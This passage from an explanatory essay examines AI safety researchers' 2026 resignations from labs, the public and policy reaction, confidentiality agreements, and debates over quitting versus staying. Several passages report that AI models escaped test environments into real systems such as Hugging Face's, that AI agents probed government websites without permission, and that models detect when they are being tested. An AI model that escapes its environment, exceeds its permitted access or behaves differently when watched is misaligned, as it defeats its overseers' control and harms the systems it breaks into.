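Several Anthropic employees went much further. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

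Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate that other researchers reject. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, said he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI killed all humans. But the admission that Anthropic had no plan came from the person responsible for much of that work, who still had a job to lose. It gave the public better evidence about the company than anything in Coxon's post.

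### How far the post travelled

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared the audiences for three public statements. Leike's 2024 thread, which included a complaint about computing power, drew 6.1 million views. Sharma's letter drew about 1 million in 48 hours. Coxon's post had passed 150 million by 10 September, according to Fortune (2026), roughly 25 times Leike's total. X can count the same person more than once, so the number of people reached may be lower. Specificity can't explain why Coxon's post drew more views than Leike's thread, since Leike made the only checkable claim of the three.

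Part of the explanation is that over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Before that, people who warned that labs might lose control of AI had to rely on hypothetical examples.

The public had also turned against the industry for more ordinary reasons. Lichtenberg cited a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% of respondents said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing and 77% worried about electricity prices. Polls had first shown majority opposition in February and March 2026, about when Sharma resigned. This may be why Coxon found a more receptive audience than Leike, though people who worry about electricity prices don't necessarily fear extinction.

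Coxon had some help with publicity too. Lambert wrote that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before posting, and that Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Lambert suspected that Coxon had also asked AI safety groups to spread the post, but offered no evidence. He thought this was opportunistic and that nobody involved expected the result. Arranged coverage can explain a strong first day, but hardly any of the many companies and campaigners that arrange exclusives get 150 million views.

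A post that is already spreading can spread further because people find a claim more plausible when they keep hearing it, and so repeat it to others. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this an availability cascade. Lichtenberg pointed out that it can happen with true claims as easily as with false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right, or that his warning was better founded than Sharma's.

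### What the resignation changed

Coxon's post had its clearest effect on his colleagues. Hubinger and Marks made their statements in reply to it, and they probably would not have made them that week otherwise.

Politicians also responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who strongly favours beating China in AI, called the risk "scary as hell". Chris Murphy, a Democrat, described "a blind race to build a death machine first". Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Representative Don Beyer linked his reaction to the resignation more directly than most, saying he hoped "warnings like these" would persuade colleagues to regulate. But Axios, in *The AI twilight zone*, described Washington as already rattled by the Hugging Face incident.

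Many of the proposals lawmakers then promoted predated Coxon's post. Solender (2026) found in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the warnings had revived existing proposals, including one to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. When Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill to have the government evaluate advanced AI, they cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked real systems. California's governor signed two bills on independent AI evaluators and auditors the day after the post, but the legislature had passed both before Coxon resigned.

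The labs' calls for a slowdown are harder to attribute to the resignation. Within a week of it, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down and promised to give outside evaluators access inside the company. Altman said OpenAI would match this. But more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs had already asked the US government in July to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, and two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also favoured voluntary slowdowns and binding rules. Coxon may have affected when Amodei published and how many people paid attention, but leaders at both companies already supported a slowdown.

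OpenAI went further on 25 September, when it paused training of its most capable models. By then it had disclosed that its AI agents had accessed or probed US and Australian government websites without permission, which was a much more direct reason to stop than a resignation at another company. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says that four days after the pause, the New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had told executives the company was supervising its model tests too loosely, and that the executives had dismissed the warning to avoid delaying releases. Coxon's post had made no allegation this specific.

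Congress passed none of the main safety proposals that month. On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to approve his kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would need to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Mark Warner tried the same procedure on 29 September with an AI risk management bill. His office said Cruz objected (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

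Cruz was negotiating a separate bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their talks ran into disagreements within days of Coxon's resignation, and by the end of the month both senators said the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said he was frustrated and that no committee could take up the bill until after the November elections.

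## What are the arguments for specific reasons and for discretion?

Within two days of Coxon's post, journalists complained that he had given his huge audience nothing to act on. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) called the post "vague, with no proof". She listed things he could have supplied, such as a project that someone could shut down, emails showing that managers had ignored a warning sign, a law he wanted passed, or the name of a leader who should step down. Taylor Lorenz, a technology journalist whom Forlini quoted, accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that it would lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle on either OpenAI or Anthropic".

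How much this matters depends on the audience. A regulator enforcing an existing rule needs a specific act, a date and preferably a document, and Coxon offered none of these. A legislature can regulate a dangerous activity without proof that any company has misbehaved, so a general warning may be enough to prompt it to act. But lawmakers who know only that insiders are frightened may well regulate the wrong thing, which is roughly what Lorenz feared.

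### Facts that only insiders have

The "Right to Warn" signatories based their case on how little outsiders know. They wrote that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, and that in 2024 the companies had only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with the public. Hilton, in a passage that thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI #8*, gave the example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. He thought it was thorough on paper, but that nobody outside would know if the teams applying it got too little time to finish their work. A leaver who disclosed how many days one team had for one model might settle that question, while a general warning that OpenAI rushes its testing would not.

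A precise charge is also fairer to the company, because the company can answer it. Aschenbrenner's account of his firing shows how specific charges can let either side respond. He said OpenAI accused him of being "unforthcoming" about who received his document, and of discussing policy with outsiders in ways it disliked. He replied that he hadn't remembered the recipients but the shared file recorded them. He also said several dozen former colleagues had confirmed that such conversations were normal. More than a week later, thezvi had seen no denial from OpenAI and counted this against the company, but warned readers that they had heard only one side.

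Companies often have legal reasons not to discuss a former employee, so a company's silence about a claim doesn't confirm it. Still, OpenAI could have used a document to contradict any of Aschenbrenner's statements, but it could hardly have done so with Kokotajlo's statement that he had lost confidence in the company.

### Leaving because of the race

Krietzberg describes Coxon accurately, but the description is a criticism only if Coxon had something to blow the whistle about. Coxon objected to the race itself and had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. He told Axios that the race could lead companies to "skip steps in the oversight process", and that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" helped to justify pushing ahead. Someone who leaves for these reasons has no incriminating evidence to publish, so their stated reason can be complete and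 honest without a specific allegation. If the public insists on an allegation, they may keep quiet or exaggerate a minor incident.

This defence doesn't cover Coxon's claim that neither company was acting responsibly. That was a judgement about their conduct, and readers could fairly ask for an example. The most concrete thing he told Axios was about the technology rather than any manager's conduct. He said that models now detect when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

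Forlini herself saw a use for vagueness, suggesting that Coxon had set an easier precedent for colleagues who "may not want to feel the pressure of bearing the burden of proof". The replies from Hubinger, Marks and Benton fit this idea, and Fortune listed them among the few concrete differences between this resignation and earlier ones. The Next Web wrote that Hubinger's estimate of the risk was newsworthy because of his job, whether or not the number was right. In *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after the post, partly because of the chief executives' calls for a slowdown.

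Forlini still thought a more specific post might already have produced some change. Nobody can test that, but the three colleagues who came forward after Coxon also mostly offered opinions, and none of them described an incident. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence came closest to a fact about the company.

### What silence tells an outsider

When a researcher quits without giving a reason, other people guess at one. After Saunders, posting as William S, answered "no comment", a reader guessed that he had signed a non-disclosure agreement and was forbidden to mention it. On LessWrong, someone asked him to confirm or deny having signed one, and said in advance how they would interpret a refusal to answer.

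Suppose 200 researchers leave a lab, and 100 of them have a grievance. Everyone is free to speak, but only 80 of those with a grievance do, and the others say nothing. Of the 120 who stay silent, 20 have a grievance, so the probability that a silent leaver has one is 20/120, or about 17%. In this invented example, silence is fairly good evidence that a person had no complaint.

Now suppose that 75% of each group, aggrieved and contented, have signed an agreement that bars them from speaking. Only 25 of the 100 aggrieved are free to speak, and 80% of those, or 20 people, do. The other 80 stay silent along with the 100 contented, so the probability that a silent person has a grievance is 80/180, or about 44%. That is close to the 50% an outsider would have assumed knowing nothing about the person, so the agreements have removed most of what the public could learn from silence. This also hurts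 a lab that treats its people well, because the public can no longer take its former employees' silence as a good sign.

Silence doesn't make a grievance more likely than it was at the start in either case. An outsider needs further evidence, such as the lack of a warm farewell, to become more suspicious. If half of the contented leavers post a warm farewell and none of the aggrieved do, 50 contented people remain silent, along with the 80 aggrieved people who are gagged or reticent. The probability that a silent leaver has a grievance then rises to 80/130, or 62%. Readers of Leike's bare "I resigned" were reasoning in roughly this way. But Sutskever posted a warm farewell after he had tried to have the chief executive fired, which is a reason to doubt that only contented people post them.

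People also stay quiet for reasons the example leaves out. Jeremy Schlatter, who worked at OpenAI in 2017, wanted to announce that the company had released him from his agreement. But he still seemed to be barred from admitting that the agreement had existed, so he wrote to the company and said nothing until it gave him permission.

Giving a reason doesn't always stop people from speculating about why a researcher left. Brundage explained his decision at length, but some readers still concluded from his later criticism of OpenAI that his real motive was different.

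### Promises, hazards and trust

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, defended discretion in a reply to the "Right to Warn" signatories. He agreed that whistleblower protections are necessary, but thought the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will". He said people at the labs had always been free to discuss AI's dangers publicly, with their leaders' support, as long as they didn't reveal confidential information. That standard would allow a general warning like Coxon's but usually not a detailed account of a safety failure. The blogger thezvi doubted that confidentiality was the only limit, because current OpenAI employees did not talk in public as though they could express views close to his own.

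Achiam also warned that disclosures from a lab "can be outright dangerous", however good the intentions. A description of how to get around a safeguard could help someone do so, and details of a security weakness could help a thief. This is a good reason to leave out technical instructions, but most claims about management don't need them. Saunders told the Senate, without explaining how, that hundreds of engineers could have stolen OpenAI's models.

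The argument that researchers should keep the promises they signed is harder to rebut. Beth Barnes signed OpenAI's exit agreement and now leads METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. She said that fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions, but that she had probably been influenced somewhat by wanting a reputation for keeping agreements, so that labs would trust her with confidential information. If leavers routinely broke such promises, labs would probably give fewer outside evaluators access, and the public would lose another source of information.

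In thezvi's opinion, companies should accept the letter's first three principles. He thought the fourth went too far because it protects people who publish confidential information after other processes fail. He preferred that someone facing a true emergency break the rules openly and accept the consequences. That would deter careless leaks, but it would also leave the public dependent on someone who is both right about the emergency and willing to be fired or sued.

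Achiam also worried about the safety staff who remain. He predicted that product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings if they reserved the right to wreck a launch or criticise it afterwards. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had sought out her opinion on ethical concerns before launches, knowing that it could delay or stop a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her example shows that a company can welcome internal objections. It is weaker evidence that colleagues would be as open with someone they expected to describe the meeting publicly after resigning, which was part of Achiam's point.

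A private briefing avoids some of these problems, since an official can receive details that would be unsafe or unlawful to publish. Briefing the company's own leaders has a poor record, though. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that he urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety", and that Altman claimed to agree but little changed. Aschenbrenner shared his security memo with directors and got a formal warning. An outside authority has less reason to protect management, but the public can't tell whether a departing researcher has briefed one unless somebody announces it.

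### Personal costs and mixed motives

Barnes thought that confidentiality agreements and the labs' informal powers did more to suppress criticism than non-disparagement clauses did. A lab can be less keen to collaborate with a critic, enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly against them, or make life harder for their friends who still work there. She added that many researchers want to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. Pressure from a lab affects people most when they speak alone, which is a reason for leavers to speak as a group, as the "Right to Warn" signatories did.

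Many leavers may also have no clear protest to report. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has talked to many people who left leading AI companies for reasons related to insufficient caution. He wouldn't usually describe them as having left in protest, and most have not directly criticised the companies since. He thinks most of them left mainly because they found the work very unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere. They chose to talk to him, so they may not be typical, but he has probably heard more private explanations than most journalists.

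The former OpenAI employee who had left partly over untrustworthy leadership, and not over safety policies, also wished that OpenAI had better security. They wrote in the same discussion that if security had been their reason for leaving, they would first have tried harder to check what measures the company already had, and would have raised specific objections internally. That is a demanding standard to meet before making a specific allegation, and a leaver who hasn't met it may be right to give a vaguer reason.

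Ngo's motives were mixed too. In a message to colleagues that Transformer published, he said he had "gradually realised how much harder it is" to contribute to making AGI go well. If a conclusion built up over years, explaining it with one incident could mislead people. But a departing researcher can say that their motives were mixed and describe the two or three events that mattered most.

### Who should hold safety and policy jobs?

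Rationalists and effective altruists have argued about these questions for years. Rationalists are a community, centred on LessWrong, that tries to reason more carefully, and effective altruists try to find the ways of doing the most good. Many safety researchers belong to one or both groups.

After the news about OpenAI's exit papers in 2024, people in these communities asked whether someone who had promised not to criticise OpenAI should hold a job that involved judging it. By one count, at least 12 former employees were working on AI policy and six on safety evaluations. One participant thought such a promise should probably rule a person out of any leadership position in AI safety, and initially said the same of confidentiality agreements. Shlegeris disagreed about confidentiality agreements. He had signed OpenAI's at least three times, for a month of work, an event and a talk, and they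 left him free to discuss anything he learned in other ways. But he thought a secret non-disparagement agreement should probably disqualify someone from roles in which people might take that person's silence about a company as a good sign.

Defenders of the people who had signed the agreement said that policy experts and evaluators usually avoid attacking individual companies anyway, so as not to seem partisan. They wanted evidence before calling anyone's silence a breach of trust. An example would be an evaluator who said something bland about OpenAI in public and was later found to have withheld something bad because of the agreement. Critics replied that outsiders would almost never get such evidence, because they can't tell whether someone is obliged to be polite or sincerely thinks well of the company.

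The critics are right about that, which is why secrecy about the agreement does more damage than the agreement itself. Barnes had sold her OpenAI equity in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work, but readers of that work couldn't have known about her promise. One participant suggested that researchers list every such agreement and its rough scope on their public profiles, and at least one person did so.

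### The 2025 call for a public stance

In 2025, Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau argued that current lab employees who care about safety and would prefer a ban on building superintelligence to the present race should say so publicly. They wanted influential employees to press their labs to allow such statements without retaliation, and to tell the public if a lab refused. They also said that everyone else in the community should praise those who joined labs and spoke out, and be "deeply skeptical" of the motives of those who joined and kept quiet.

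They argued that public statements would help people coordinate. Many people may privately want the race to stop, but each has little reason to act without knowing that others agree, which public statements would show them. Bagiński and Buteau also thought that silence let people slowly adjust their beliefs to suit their employer.

Nanda, who was still at Google DeepMind, declined. He doubted that a ban was politically achievable, and he expected a public statement either to go unnoticed or to annoy colleagues and reduce his influence over how the company builds its models. He said large companies let employees talk to journalists on the understanding that they will avoid damaging headlines, and that communications staff often require the right to edit a podcast. Employees who cause trouble stop getting permission. He advised the public to assume that anyone representing a large company is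 not fully speaking their mind.

Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing for a halt to superintelligence development, thought this misled policymakers. Elected officials had told him that they noticed when lab researchers described enormous risks but never asked for the race to stop. He thought that if a lab withdrew a researcher's permission to speak because they had called the situation reckless, the researcher should consider leaving and publicly giving that as the reason. This reason would be unusually easy to check, since it would be something the company had done.

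Several lab employees answered the call in the discussion. An OpenAI researcher wrote that racing to superintelligence before anyone knew how to keep it from killing everyone "seems really bad". One Anthropic employee who works on capabilities supported a global moratorium and said that expressing such views inside the company carried little social penalty. But a former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind remembered "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly at both companies, often with no concrete consequence worth fearing. Another participant objected to the proposed norm because it could pressure people into making statements more extreme than their beliefs.

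### Quitting loudly or refusing openly

When Coxon resigned in September 2026, people on LessWrong were already arguing about whether those who object to a lab's work should resign at all. One proposal was that they stay, openly refuse to do harmful work, and wait for the company to fire them. Its author predicted that a firing over a moral refusal would make bigger headlines than a resignation, and would damage the remaining staff's trust so badly that managers might negotiate instead. An open refusal would also produce a story that others could check, because it would involve a task, an objection and management's response.

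Critics thought the company could easily avoid giving anyone that story by moving the objector to a harmless job and waiting for a mistake that made a dismissal look reasonable. A safety researcher would be especially vulnerable, because the company could say it had assigned them safety work and they had refused to do it. Someone who resigns chooses when to leave and how to explain it, and everyone can see what happened. Several people cited the coverage of Coxon's exit as evidence that quitting works, though one pointed out that he first had to find an interested journalist. An OpenAI employee had in fact refused capabilities work since their first day, but credited this to a relaxed first manager, an existing reputation and a different culture at the time.

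The proposal also assumes that objectors can tell harmful work from safe work. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that refusing capabilities work does not solve the problem, because most of the labs' safety work "enables or excuses continued scaling". On that view, a safety researcher who stays but refuses capabilities work still helps the lab look responsible.

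People who favour staying at the labs worry about who would replace those who leave. In an earlier discussion, under *Do you work at an AI lab?*, one commenter put the chance of AI killing everyone above 50% but still advised concerned researchers to stay. The commenter argued that their replacements would probably be almost as capable and care much less about the danger, and that a lab full of worried employees might one day persuade its managers to pause. In 2026 another participant applied this argument to disclosure, saying that if everyone who worries about AI risk resigns, the labs will employ fewer people who would admit to an incident or push to publish it. Someone else replied that staying should be compared with what a person who leaves can do from outside with the same effort, and thought that Kokotajlo had done more good by quitting than he could have by staying.
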